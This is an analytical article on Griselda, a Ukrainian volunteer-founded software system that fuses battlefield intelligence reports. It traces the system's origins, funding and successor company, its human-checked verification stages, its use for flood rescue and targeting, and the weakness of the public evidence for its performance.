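# Griselda: Ukraine's AI system for fusing battlefield intelligence reports

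## What is Griselda, and who built it?

Griselda is Ukrainian software that gathers reports about Russian forces from many sources, checks them against one another and passes the results to military units. Volunteers in Kyiv started work on it in March 2022, in the second week of Russia's full-scale invasion, and it later became the product of a private company. Soldiers decide what to do with the results, and the software itself carries out no attacks.

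Griselda is based on data fusion, which means combining reports from different kinds of source into one picture of what is where. Militaries commonly sort sources by how the information reaches them. Human intelligence (HUMINT) comes from people, such as a resident who watched a column drive past. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from material anyone can find, including news and social media. Signals intelligence (SIGINT) comes from intercepted transmissions, and imagery intelligence (IMINT) comes from satellites and aircraft. Griselda's main investor listed all four when describing the product to the press, according to AIN.UA's *Ukrainian startup Griselda raises $600,000 from Finnish-Ukrainian fund Double Tap Investments* (2025).

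A resident may mistake one vehicle for another, a social media post may be planted, and a satellite photograph may be a day old. Fusion software compares reports about the same place and time to check whether they agree. Agreement is only useful if the sources are independent, because three posts that repeat one rumour amount to one report.

Griselda most often delivers its results through Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map and situational awareness system. Engineers at Aerorozvidka, a non-governmental organisation, began Delta in 2016 to support fighters in Donbas. A centre inside the Ministry of Defence has run it since 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Staff in eight cities along the front combine data from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and reconnaissance units. Delta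 has more than 200,000 users, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). Griselda is therefore one of many feeds into a much larger state system, which also does some fusing itself.

Griselda's developers belong to Brave1, the defence technology cluster that the Ukrainian government launched in April 2023. Brave1 gives developers grants and access to the military, and connects soldiers, engineers, officials and investors, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It’s Paying Off*. Membership is not a strong endorsement, because developers had registered more than 3,500 defence technologies in Ukraine by 2026, according to Brave1 figures repeated by Nikitina (2026) in *ШІ замість аналітиків* ("AI instead of analysts").

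### Two rooms in the city administration

Most of what is public about Griselda's beginnings comes from one participant, Dmytro Shamrai, in an interview that Lebedeva (2024) published as *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces* on 31 March 2024, two years after the events. Shamrai was a campaigner rather than a soldier or an intelligence analyst. He had spent 15 years pushing for the regulation of medical cannabis and a more humane Ukrainian drug policy, and he sat on the board of an organisation called Hemp Freedom March. In 2015 he and some friends also launched Benefactor, an online platform where people could post requests for help and others could answer them. Benefactor and Griselda both depend on strangers sending in messages that somebody has to match with a response, though Shamrai does not connect the two himself.

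At the end of February 2022, he and his friends joined a volunteer territorial defence formation in Kyiv, headquartered in the Kyiv City State Administration building. They looked for cables, set up printers, repaired computers and used their contacts to get equipment from companies, worth about a million dollars by Shamrai's estimate. During this work they had the idea of a system that would structure several streams of disordered data and pass them into software the military already used. His commander agreed to let them try.

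Shamrai then called a friend, Oleksiy Teplukhin, one of the developers of a military app called Armor (*Bronya* in Ukrainian). His work on Armor mattered because they hoped to send data to it and to another system, Kropyva. Work began on 5 March 2022. Teplukhin brought in colleagues to make a team of five, and all of them enrolled in the volunteer formation. They lived in the administration building, where they slept on the floor, ate in the canteen downstairs and had two rooms as offices.

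They first built a bot on Telegram, the messaging service, to which civilians could send what they had seen. Shamrai says people got things confused and passed on mistakes in good faith. Russia also planted false reports, which a bot that only forwarded messages would have passed on. In the first months, he says, these were often meant to steer Ukrainian forces towards civilian targets. Lebedeva quotes no figures for this early stage.

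The team dealt with bad information by gathering more data. To judge a report about a place, they wanted to know what had happened there the day before and the week before, whether Russian troops had already been there and in what numbers, and whether any other source supported the report. They kept adding sources to answer such questions, and the bot grew into a system. By this account, Griselda began fusing reports mainly to guard against bad information, and only secondarily to handle large volumes of it. The account comes from a founder, who gave it when the project was looking for support, and it may be too neat. It is consistent with the design, though, since a human operator on the team still checks processed reports before they go out.

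The programmers often played gangsta rap to drown out the explosions and gunfire outside, and they named the system Griselda because they thought the name was suitably "gangsta". Shamrai does not explain the reference, but it is presumably to the Colombian drug trafficker Griselda Blanco or to the American rap label that took her name.

### From donations to investors

The project had little public profile in its first year. In 2023, some time after Brave1's launch in April, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's Minister of Digital Transformation, announced the system on social media. Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence* and Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has developed a unique AI-based intelligence gathering system* both carried his post. Fedorov credited Griselda to "members of the Brave1 defense-tech cluster" and wrote that its team was working with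 several units of the armed forces, the Special Operations Forces, the Security Service and the Ministry of Defence. He added that the technology was already integrated with Delta and four apps, including Armor and Kropyva. The volunteers had been at work for 13 months when Brave1 opened, so Griselda was not a government product, though Fedorov's phrase about the cluster has helped lead some readers to think it was. His post also promoted Brave1, ending with an invitation to other developers to submit their projects through it.

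Militarnyi describes the team at that point as a mix of volunteers, veterans, serving and mobilised soldiers, programmers, sociologists and military experts. In March 2024 Shamrai said the team had "several dozen" developers, operators and grant seekers, most of them still volunteers. Donations and grants paid for everything. He said government agencies were already customers, and he hoped Griselda would in time become "a fully-fledged socially responsible business". He also hoped the system would grow into a common information space for all of Ukraine's defence bodies.

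Griselda and Delta both started with volunteers outside the state. The Ministry of Defence absorbed Delta, which became the common space. Griselda went to private investors, and its team began to present it abroad. Novikov.ua reported that "the startup Griselda" had demonstrated its product for merging combat intelligence at the second Polish Military Field Experiments. The event ran from 20 to 24 May, probably in 2024, when those dates fell on Monday to Friday. The Polish cyber defence command coordinated the exercise to test technologies that Poland's forces might adopt.

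Griselda's funding became public on 7 March 2025. Double Tap Investments, which AIN.UA calls a Finnish-Ukrainian fund, had led a $600,000 round, and Griselda had received another $250,000 in grants in the second half of 2024. TechUkraine's *Ukrainian AI Startup Griselda Secures Over $600K Investment to Revolutionize Intelligence* gives the fullest account of the deal. In it, Oles Khudoba, a founder of Double Tap, says the fund had worked with the team for more than a year and invested after "the establishment of Griselda's legal structure", so the fund was already involved while the volunteer project was becoming a company. Khudoba does not name the source of the grants or say what share of the company the fund's investment bought.

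Double Tap may not have invested the whole sum itself. Odessa Journal's *Double Tap Investments has invested in the Ukrainian defense startup*, an article about a different deal from early 2025, puts the fund's average investment at $100,000 to $300,000. Either the fund put at least twice its usual maximum into Griselda or other investors joined the round. The word "led" in the AIN.UA report suggests that others joined, but Tech.eu's *Ukrainian startup Griselda* (2026), an entry in a funding database, lists Double Tap as the only investor. It gives the amount as €553,000, roughly the same sum.

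Coverage of this round also gives a different account of the company's origins. Vestbee's *Ukrainian startup Griselda secures $600k to scale data-driven military solutions* (2025) reports that Teplukhin founded Griselda in 2023, and TechUkraine also calls him its founder. Neither mentions Shamrai. If Shamrai's account is even roughly right, the work cannot have started in 2023. Somebody might have first registered a company that year, although in March 2024 Shamrai still spoke of a business as something for the future. It is not public whether he left, stepped back or stopped giving interviews.

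By then the firm was also selling to civilians. Vestbee lists two products. G-Rescue collects messages from social media and messaging platforms, analyses their meaning, filters them by location and shows rescuers a map with the urgent cases first. The team did very similar work in June 2023, when volunteers asked for help sorting rescue messages after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. The other product, the Griselda Recovery Management System, tracks the condition of infrastructure, requests for equipment and the progress of repairs.

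### The Finnish joint venture

On 10 February 2025, a month before the Double Tap news, the Finnish defence group Summa Defence announced in a press release, *Drones, AI and Data Play Crucial Role in Ukraine War* (2025), that it was establishing a joint venture with Griselda and would hold the majority of it. Summa was already working on drones, which produce data, and Griselda would supply the software to make sense of that data. Jussi Holopainen, Summa's chief executive, promised that the tools would become available to NATO countries. The release gives no sum, no name for the new company and no date for its formation.

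The venture probably never did business. Summa Defence's *Financial Statements and Board of Directors' Report* for 2025 doesn't mention it among the year's key events or in the description of the group's three business areas. It would fit best in the New Technologies area, but that consists of a maker of augmented-reality headsets and a drone company. Summa Defence's *Half-year report January–June 2026* (2026) lists the same two companies there eighteen months after the venture was announced.

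A joint venture with Griselda could exist without appearing in these reports' formal list of subsidiaries, even if Summa held a majority stake, because the list covers only companies that Summa owns outright. The list also omits the group's shipyard, which brings in most of its sales. The sales figures are stronger evidence. Summa divides all revenue from its continuing operations among the three business areas, and New Technologies took in €0.2 million in the first half of 2026, including headsets and drones. If a venture with Griselda existed inside that area, it was earning almost nothing.

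Summa had troubles that would explain this. Holopainen stepped down as chief executive in November 2025. In May 2026 the group warned that its working capital would last about two months, and in June it took an €8 million bridge loan. A small Ukrainian software venture could easily have lapsed during this period, though neither company appears to have announced that it did.

### G-Next Intelligence

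In April 2026 Teplukhin announced another investment, this time as founder and chief executive of G-Next Intelligence. The Danish fund Final Frontier led the round, according to dev.ua's *Another Ukrainian defense-tech startup has attracted pre-seed investment*, and the parties did not disclose the amount. Niels Vejrup Carlsen founded Final Frontier in 2024 after 17 years at another Danish venture fund. Its backers include Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, according to Tech.eu's *Former NATO Secretary backs Final Frontier's defencetech Fund* (2025).

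An American fund, UAID, joined the round in May. dev.ua's *Texas Defense Fund UAID invested in Ukrainian startup G-Next Intelligence* reports that the fund reviewed the company in about 15 days, and that its head, Allan Reagan, said field commanders had told his team the system exceeded expectations. InVenture's *US-based UAID Fund invests in Ukrainian Defense Tech startup G-Next Intelligence* identifies military units as the main clients. In July Nikitina reported that G-Next was in talks with several European defence agencies and planned to open an office in an EU country by the end of 2026.

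G-Next may be Griselda under a new name. The product sounds much the same. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense tech firm raises funds to expand globally* describes a platform that joins fragmented data sources into "a single operational picture", and G-Next, like Griselda, offers it for both military and humanitarian work. The company said in April 2026 that Ukraine's Defence Forces were already using the platform. That is unusual for a firm raising pre-seed money, normally the first outside investment a startup takes, but it would make sense if G-Next had inherited its software.

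Other details fit better with G-Next being a separate company. Griselda had already taken its first outside investment in 2025, so G-Next's pre-seed round a year later suggests a new legal entity with new shareholders. In August 2026, Tech.eu's database still listed Griselda under its own name, based in Kyiv, with no funding round after March 2025, though this is weaker evidence because such entries can be out of date. None of the reports on G-Next mentions Griselda, Double Tap or Shamrai, which would be odd if it were the same company and wanted credit for four years of wartime use.

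G-Next is probably a successor, a new company in which Teplukhin continues the same work, perhaps with the same code. Neither Teplukhin nor the investors have said so publicly, and G-Next could also be the original company under a new name or a separate firm operating alongside it. It is therefore unclear who owns Griselda's software now and whether Double Tap still has a stake in it. The commanders' praise that Reagan passed on also can't count as evidence about Griselda, because they were judging a system with a different name.

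## How does Griselda turn raw reports into intelligence?

The Telegram bot of March 2022 took only messages from civilians. By 2023, Fedorov was listing satellites, drones, social networks, news media and hacked enemy databases as sources, in a post carried by Militarnyi. Shamrai gave nearly the same list in a 2024 interview published by Lebedeva, and added electronic intelligence, which includes intercepted radio traffic. Neither man named the hacked databases or said who had hacked them.

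Griselda collects some information automatically with scraper bots, programs that copy new posts from websites and channels, according to *Five Ukrainian war startups taking on Russia’s brute force*, an October 2023 Euromaidan Press article. The article also mentions modules for the "automatic decryption of radio messages". The Ukrainian word *rozshyfrovka* can mean either decryption or transcription, so the modules may turn intercepted speech into text rather than break codes.

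Several outside OSINT teams also supply Griselda with material, according to *«Бойові софти» на службі Сил оборони* ("Combat software in the service of the Defence Forces"), a study for which Aniskina (2025) interviewed Shamrai. The developers have also built G-Radar and G-Sensors on Griselda's core to gather data from counter-battery radars, which track shells in flight to locate the gun that fired them. Shamrai complained that the radars come from "all times and all countries", so their output presumably needs converting into a common format. A related system, Karma, in use since January 2024, handles only signals intelligence. Shamrai says the core adapts quickly, and that at the Polish exercises in 2024 the team built a tool to a given specification in three days.

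Shamrai also told Aniskina that Delta had handed over all its information streams to be combined this way, apparently to Griselda. If so, data flows both ways between the two systems, and a report that Griselda sends to Delta could come back in one of those streams and look like confirmation from a second source. The developers may well label their own items to prevent this, but Shamrai does not mention it.

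Militarnyi quotes an assurance that Griselda holds no data on the positions of Ukrainian forces and never will. A hacker who broke in would therefore learn little about where Ukrainian units are. The drawback is that Griselda cannot check a reported sighting of Russian armour against Ukrainian positions to see whether the vehicles are actually Ukrainian. Somebody has to do this later, in Delta or at the unit.

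### Four checks

Euromaidan Press lists four stages between a raw report and a finished one. Software makes the first pass, which the article calls superficial, checking for duplicates, outdated reports and disinformation. It then combines what remains into a block of information with the status "New Ticket".

How quickly a report goes out of date depends on what it describes. In an interview with Demian Shevko of The New Voice of Ukraine, which Low (2026) reposted in *Data Is Ammunition*, Teplukhin gave the example of a multiple rocket launcher that fires a few ranging rockets, corrects its aim with the help of a drone, launches a full salvo and drives off. Ukrainian forces have seven minutes to hit it, sometimes five. A barracks may stay where it is for weeks. A sensible filter would treat an hour-old report of a launcher as outdated and one of a barracks as current, but the developers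 have not explained how their filter sets the time limit.

An operator then opens the ticket, checks whether it is relevant and its coordinates are valid, and corrects the data if necessary. An error of just 0.01 degrees of latitude moves a point by more than a kilometre, which is often enough to put it in the next village.

The ticket, now marked "processed", goes to a military analyst, who can compare it with the original message and edit it. This comparison can catch errors that can't be seen in the ticket alone, for example if a resident wrote that the tanks had left and the software recorded only the tanks.

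Software also makes the final pass, which Euromaidan Press says is meant to train the neural network and prevent errors that operators may have introduced by hand. These purposes can conflict. If an operator moves a column from the village where the software placed it to another village, the network should learn from the change if the operator was right, but the software should flag it if the operator made a mistake. The article does not explain how the system distinguishes the two cases.

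Another limit of training on corrections is that it makes the network's output more like the judgements of operators and analysts, which is an improvement only where those judgements are right. Improving the output further would require knowing whether the column was really there, and none of the four stages establishes that. Militarnyi reports that the team gets feedback from users, but Shamrai says the team does not know what the military decides to do with a report.

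### The barracks in the cultural centre

Shamrai explained the process to Lebedeva's readers using the example of a report that Russian soldiers have a barracks in the cultural centre of a village, Ivankove, with a lot of equipment around it. The team checks for other sources and earlier Russian presence, as it learned to do with the Telegram bot's messages, and also looks at what else is nearby.

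A satellite image could show vehicles outside the building but not who sleeps in it. An intercepted conversation could reveal that a unit had moved into the village without identifying the building. Together with a resident's message, they would be much stronger evidence than any one of the three alone. The surroundings matter because a cultural centre is normally a civilian building, and a false report of a barracks there would have suited Russia's early attempts to draw Ukrainian fire onto civilians.

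Shamrai says that the operator, an employee of Griselda, ultimately decides whether the evidence is good enough, and that the process often takes a few seconds. Two operators work on each shift, and a new one can learn the job in a few hours. Operators decide only whether to trust the report, while the military decides whether to attack the building and has its own legal duty to verify a target.

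Shamrai says the operator makes the final decision, whereas Euromaidan Press reported that an analyst came after the operator. He may have left the analyst out of a short explanation, or the team may have dropped that stage. Euromaidan Press reported that the team employed hundreds of people, while Shamrai counted several dozen about five months later. A smaller team would have found it harder to keep analysts on duty, but the two counts may not measure the same thing, since "hundreds" could include occasional volunteers.

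The difference matters because operators train for only a few hours. In that time a person can learn to use the screens and spot an obvious error, such as a coordinate in the middle of a lake, but probably not to tell an artillery position from a decoy. That may be acceptable if an experienced analyst reviews the ticket afterwards. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on the software's sorting or make a difficult judgement with little preparation.

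According to Lebedeva's article, Griselda produced about 4,000 targets a week in 2023. If two operators were on duty at all hours, each would have approved one roughly every five minutes, so the volume of finished reports alone would not have forced them to work in seconds. They would have needed to go much faster only if they were also rejecting a great many tickets, or if some reports were too urgent to wait.

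Some units appear to do without Griselda's operators. Aniskina reports that the team has built closed versions for particular units, and that the developers cannot see the data these versions process. The units presumably provide their own people to check the tickets. Shamrai told her that a person can learn to operate the system in two hours. Each unit would then decide how carefully to check its reports, and the four stages may not describe how a closed version works.

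### Why copies matter

Removing duplicates can determine whether a false report gets through. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers. The developers have not said that Griselda uses this formula.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a claim about a barracks is true before any report arrives. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report is four times as likely to come in if the barracks exists as if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then multiplies the odds by four for each independent report:

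- After one report the odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.
- After two independent reports they are 16 to 9, or 64%.
- After three independent reports they are 64 to 9, or about 88%.

Now suppose one person posts the claim and two others copy it. The two would have copied it whether or not the barracks existed, so their posts add no evidence and the probability stays at 31%. An operator who mistook the three posts for independent reports would put it at 88%. Anyone planting a false target therefore has good reason to post it from several accounts.

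A filter can also discard independent reports as duplicates. If three residents each see the barracks and send similar messages, software that treats them as copies will leave the operator's estimate at 31% when the evidence supports 88%, and a real barracks may never be mapped. Wording is a poor guide to whether reports are independent, because people paraphrase rumours and honest witnesses sometimes use the same phrases. The time and origin of each message help more. Evidence of a different kind, such as a satellite image showing vehicles, is better still because a Telegram rumour cannot produce it.

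The starting chance matters as much as the reports do, so Shamrai has good reason to ask whether Russian troops have been in the village before. If they have, the starting chance might be 50%, and a single report would raise it to 80%. If the village is far from any known Russian position, the starting chance might be 1%, and even three independent reports would raise it only to 39%.

### Rescue requests after the Kakhovka dam

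In June 2023 the team used the same methods to help flood victims after the Kakhovka dam was destroyed on the 6th. People stranded on roofs got all their friends to call the emergency services and write to every chat they could find. Shamrai told Lebedeva that one person's rescue could generate 50 messages, and that the person might already have left.

Griselda and another Ukrainian team, TEMB Military, built a Telegram bot called "Evacuation from Water", according to Rubryka's *Ukrainian military tech companies develop chatbot to assist rescuers in evacuation* (2023). People used the bot to request help for themselves or their relatives. Neural networks sorted the requests, which the developers said took seconds, and the bot forwarded them to the State Emergency Service, the regional military administration and volunteers. The bot received 500 requests on its first day, most of them for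 several people and animals. It kept coordinates off public chats and maps, where Russian forces could have used them for shelling.

Volunteers worked from a separate chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and used emoji to mark each request as in progress, completed or failed. These marks went back into the main system automatically, so that two crews would not go to the same place. The developers also asked people to report evacuations that had already happened. The rescue bot therefore collected a record of how each case ended, which the four military stages lacked.

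In a flood, fifty messages about one stranded person mainly waste boats and bury other people's requests, whereas fifty messages about one barracks can make a false claim look true. Rescuers can reasonably send a boat on a single unconfirmed message, because losing a life is far worse than wasting a trip, but such a message is a very bad reason to fire at a building. Software that serves both purposes therefore needs to accept rescue requests on much weaker evidence than it requires for targets.

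Griselda later offered G-Rescue as a product for the same kind of work. The Kakhovka bot relied on people sending it requests, whereas G-Rescue gathers posts and messages itself. These are harder to sort because a bot can ask for an address, while a relative's post may contain only a street name and a plea for help. Vestbee does not name any emergency service that has used the product.

### How much of the work does AI do?

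Fedorov described Griselda as a system based on artificial intelligence, but people closer to the software have described a smaller role for AI. Shamrai told Lebedeva that AI does part of the processing. According to AIN.UA, when Double Tap invested in March 2025, Khudoba said the deal would let Griselda develop its platform further "by using artificial intelligence and advanced recognition algorithms". This suggests that much of the AI work was still to come.

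Teplukhin was blunter in the interview that Low reposted in March 2026. Shevko asked how much worse the system would perform without any of its AI modules. Teplukhin answered that it would remain effective, and compared AI's current role in decision-making to "cream on top". He estimated that organising data properly can bring an army to roughly 90% of its maximum possible effectiveness, and that AI is needed for the remaining 10%. He also guessed that AI now delivers perhaps 5% of what it will eventually be able to do, a figure he attributed to "professional intuition" rather than research. He gave no measurements to support the 90% figure either.

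He was speaking as head of G-Next. In the interview he mentions Griselda only in passing, as one of the systems Russia is trying to copy, so his estimate may not fit Griselda exactly. His low estimate of AI's share is still striking because he has AI software to sell.

His examples are more persuasive than his percentages. In one, a radar detection appears on a screen until another replaces it, and the information is lost if nobody was looking. Saving it requires a database, but not AI. He also describes Russian soldiers running one at a time through an area under constant observation. Most of them die, but a few get through, and keeping count shows that eight have gathered in one place, perhaps for an assault. This is mostly addition, but the system must avoid counting a soldier twice when two drones film him.

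Teplukhin makes an exception for image recognition. No army could hire a million people to watch all the video from the front and identify equipment in real time, so the job requires AI. Griselda's first filter probably falls in between. Ordinary code can find exact copies of a message, but language models are much better at matching two differently worded accounts of one event.

The developers have not published which models Griselda uses, how confident an operator must be before approving a report, or how often approved reports turn out to be wrong. Security is a fair reason for some of these omissions. Aniskina says she could not publish certain details of the systems' functions, tools and data sources for security reasons, and if Russia knew the confidence threshold, it could more easily plant reports that just meet it. An overall error rate would be much less useful to an enemy, and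 without one nobody outside the project can tell whether the four stages catch most false reports or only the obvious ones. The developers may not have a reliable figure themselves, since calculating one would require the military to tell them what it found at each location.

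## How is Griselda used in the war, and how good is the evidence?

Griselda's regular customers seem to be mostly headquarters staff. In the 2024 interview that Lebedeva published, Shamrai said the team worked mainly with J-2, J-5 and J-9, NATO-style labels for the staff sections that handle intelligence, planning and cooperation with civilians. He did not mention J-3, which runs current operations and would normally deal with a target that has just appeared. He may simply have left it out, but planners usually need a picture of an area built up over days and can wait longer for information than a gun crew can.

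Shamrai said that besides targets on a map, Griselda can give units that move often a general description of their new area, so they spend less time getting to know it. Euromaidan Press adds that situation centres and intelligence units use Griselda to search for information about the enemy, prepare reports and "verify military hypotheses". For instance, a staff that suspects a coming river crossing could look for earlier sightings of pontoons nearby. The article also lists work "against ISR" (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), which probably means finding the equipment Russia uses to watch Ukrainian positions.

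Griselda also supplies targets. In an interview for Aniskina's 2025 study, Shamrai said it works at all levels of command and can be used for target designation, which means giving a target's location to the people who will fire at it. In a 2023 post carried by Militarnyi, Fedorov listed Ukrop, GisArta, Armor and Kropyva as apps already connected to Griselda. Armor calculates how to aim a tank gun, mortar or howitzer at something the crew cannot see, and its developers say it cuts the time needed to hit a target from about 30 minutes to between five and seven. GisArta matches targets with artillery in range. Shamrai later listed Delta, Kropyva, Armor and ATAK, an American map app, but didn't say whether the connections to Ukrop and GisArta still worked.

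It is much less clear which units use the system. Fedorov named whole organisations and said the team "cooperates with several units" in them, which could mean anything from daily use to a few meetings. A text reposted by Novikov adds military intelligence (GUR) to the list and describes Griselda as deployed throughout the Ukrainian armed forces.

That description is hard to reconcile with Aniskina's report that a year later Griselda had not yet completed codification, the state procedure that registers a product for military supply. Shamrai complained that the procedure calls for software to come with its own hardware, so a small team would have to buy servers for "sums in the billions", presumably of hryvnias. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a CSIS study, credits the government with simplifying the rules for adopting commercial technology, but Shamrai evidently had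 not felt much benefit. Units were using Griselda anyway, but such informal use probably leaves few procurement records from which an outsider could count the users.

The people Aniskina consulted who use or build the receiving systems did not mention Griselda, so they do not confirm the connections. A soldier who uses Delta listed Virazh, Kropyva, Graphite and ATAK among the systems connected to it. One of Armor's developers said the app could take in data on enemy targets from other systems but did not name any. Neither was trying to give a complete list, so the omissions are not evidence against the connections.

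The best outside confirmation came from a cyberattack. *Fake Military Apps Try to Steal Login and GPS Data* (Apostol, 2024) reported a September 2024 warning from CERT-UA, Ukraine's state computer emergency team, that attackers were sending soldiers links to fake military apps over Signal. One app posed as Griselda and another as Ochi, a surveillance system. According to UNN, the Griselda link opened a copy of the project's website and offered a "mobile version" that was malware able to steal contacts and record keystrokes. The attackers presumably expected soldiers to recognise the name and want the app. This is decent evidence that Griselda was known in the army in 2024, but it doesn't show how many soldiers used it.

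CERT-UA's parent agency also said no mobile version of Griselda existed. According to the text on Novikov's site, soldiers receive the finished data through a secure application on a computer, tablet or phone. Both statements could be true if that application was Delta or Armor.

### The output figures

The known totals are all for periods in the first two years of the war. The monthly figures below are simple conversions of those totals, and the 2022 figure counts from 5 March, when work began.

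| Period | Published figure | Monthly equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | almost 250,000 pieces of information | about 25,000 | Lebedeva, March 2024 |
| 2023 | about 4,000 targets a week | about 17,000 | Lebedeva, March 2024 |
| Autumn 2023 | over 25,000 targets a month | over 25,000 | Euromaidan Press, October 2023 |

The two figures for 2023 differ by nearly half. Output may have grown during the year, which would put an autumn month above the average. The articles may also count different things, since Lebedeva writes of targets that the military received and Euromaidan Press of targets that Griselda processed. If both figures were right for the same months, about 30% of the processed targets never reached the military. That would be the closest public figure to a rejection rate, but it depends on two journalists' wording.

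The total for 2022, spread over ten months, also comes to about 25,000 a month. A less flattering explanation is therefore that Euromaidan Press may have received this old average, and that "pieces of information" may have become "targets" along the way. The match could be a coincidence, but the difference between the two terms is large, since three messages about one barracks are three pieces of information and at most one target.

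Even the lower figure, 4,000 a week, cannot be a count of separate Russian weapons. That would be 208,000 a year, many times the number of tanks, guns and launchers that Russia had in Ukraine. The total must include repeated sightings, and probably also buildings and infantry positions. A howitzer that moves every night could count as seven targets in a week. Counting this way is reasonable because each new position is worth knowing, but nobody can calculate a success rate by comparing the total with figures for destroyed equipment.

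The published speed is also uncertain, because two sources disagree about what the 28-second figure measures and whether it is typical. Fedorov's post gave it as the time between information appearing in the system and somebody receiving it. Euromaidan Press reported it as the team's record, measured from the arrival of the information to its appearance in the system. Either Fedorov presented a best case as normal, or the team's own account changed between the two articles.

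The 28-second figure is easier to believe as a record than as a typical time. An operator and an analyst were both supposed to check each report, and 28 seconds would leave them hardly any time to read it. A radar detection with exact coordinates might get through that fast, but a resident's vague message about a column "near the bridge" surely would not. The time is also measured only from when the information arrives, so it would exclude an hour the resident spent looking for a phone signal.

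A typical time would be more useful than a record. Teplukhin's rocket launcher drives off after five to seven minutes, so a system that usually took ten minutes would be too slow, even if it had once taken 28 seconds. One that usually took two minutes would still leave time to fire at the launcher.

The only published figure on battlefield results is for Karma, a signals intelligence system built on Griselda. Aniskina reports the developers' estimate that Karma tripled the number of Russian artillery crews destroyed. She gives no starting number, period or military unit, so the increase could be a few crews or hundreds. More drones or a fresh supply of shells could also have caused much of the rise. Isolating Karma's effect would require comparing units that had it with similar units that did not, and the developers do not mention any such comparison.

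### Demonstrations in Poland

Griselda's developers have shown it to at least one foreign military and perhaps two. The better-supported case is the Polish exercise of May 2024, which Shamrai also mentioned to Aniskina. The text on Novikov's site describes a test at the exercise to see whether Griselda could work with Jasmine, battlefield management software from the Polish company Teldat. It doesn't give the result but reports, citing unnamed sources, that the chief of the Polish General Staff, Wiesław Kukuła, was very impressed. There is no sign that Poland bought Griselda.

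The same text is the only source for the claim that Griselda was demonstrated to American special forces, the Green Berets, during exercises in Poland in December 2023. Novikov credits the text to a Telegram channel called Militarist, so its unnamed sources are at least two steps away from the reader.

It also contains several mistakes. It assigns the special unit Omega to the Security Service, but Omega belongs to the National Guard. It calls the Americans the "10th Special Operations Group", but the army's unit is the 10th Special Forces Group. It calls one of the apps "Pantsir", which is evidently the name Armor after two translations. It describes both founders as computer experts who have served in the armed forces since the war began, but Shamrai was a drug policy campaigner who joined a volunteer formation.

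Some of these are translation errors and do not make the December demonstration untrue. The story is plausible, since American special forces often train in Poland and a team looking for foreign partners would have been glad to meet them, but it needs a better source. The claim that Omega and GUR use Griselda needs one even more, because the developers' own interviews support the account of the Polish exercise but not this claim.

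### Where the coverage comes from

Much of the coverage repeats what interested parties said. Militarnyi's report consists almost entirely of Fedorov's post and the developers' description of their product. Euromaidan Press chose Griselda as one of five promising startups from Brave1, the cluster Fedorov was promoting, and took its figures from the Griselda team. Fedorov has since become defence minister, and a photograph of him with Teplukhin accompanies the March 2026 interview that Low reposted. The figures may still be accurate, but Fedorov's post and the Euromaidan Press profile do not count as two independent confirmations.

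The funding stories are no more independent. AIN.UA acknowledges that Double Tap supplied the news of its investment. dev.ua's *Ukrainian intelligence AI startup Griselda raises $600,000 in investment* relies on statements by the fund's two founders and Teplukhin. In its English version, one of the investors praises Griselda as "an innovative Ukrainian food company". The Ukrainian word for a product company can also mean a grocery business, and apparently nobody checked the translation. These stories are good evidence that an investment took place, but the investors had a financial reason to praise the software.

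Aniskina's study is the most careful of the published accounts. She asked the developers of several systems the same questions and also consulted soldiers. But she deliberately wrote from the developers' point of view and left users' experience for later research, so when she writes in the Griselda chapter that users praise the interface, she is relaying Shamrai's account. She says the study is about software proven in combat, but the developer of ComBat, another system she covers at length, told her it could not be called a fully proven product. So the inclusion of a chapter on a system is weak evidence that the system works well.

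Reporters with no stake in the company have written about Ukraine's military AI in general. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, a Reuters report that ThePrint also carried, covers AI that flies drones at targets, helps plan operations and analyses Russian missile attacks, but does not appear to mention Griselda. The evidence lacks an account from a soldier, named or anonymous, who used the system for some months and could say how often its reports were right.

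### Griselda beside the systems of 2026

When Griselda began, few Ukrainian units had software that could sort large numbers of reports. By 2026, Griselda faced considerable competition in this and related work.

Avengers, a Defence Ministry system, recognises Russian equipment in drone video. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do* gives a detection time of 2.2 seconds, which probably refers to Avengers. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence companies may train their own models on Ukraine's footage through a related platform, Avengers Labs, without taking the data out of it. Clarity similarly reads drone photographs and places them on a map in seconds. UNITED24 Media reports that Clarity has more than 250 users and names some of their units, including Achilles and Nemesis, while Griselda's developers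 have never been that specific about who uses their system.

SPECTR and Marichka are meant to help with the next step, deciding what to do. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*, Ukraine's A1 AI Center is testing SPECTR to automate headquarters work and predict Russian manoeuvres. Sereda writes in *The ‘Marichka’ AI system will reduce the time taken to make decisions* that Marichka suggests courses of action to commanders and is supposed to cut a process of up to 12 hours to a few minutes, but that an armed forces research institute is still developing it. The OECD's *Ukrainian Military Deploys AI System 'Marichka' for Battlefield Decision Support* (2026) describes Marichka as already introduced, but that entry is an AI-generated summary, so Sereda's account is safer to rely on.

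Palantir, the American data company, does some of both jobs. According to The Insider, Time magazine reported in early 2024 that the Ukrainian military was using Palantir's technology to analyse large amounts of intelligence. RBC-Ukraine reports that command posts for long-range strike drones use newer Palantir software, PRISMA, which uses data on Russian radar coverage and earlier interceptions to help attacks get through. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) presents Marichka as a challenge to Palantir's remaining hold on Ukraine's military software.

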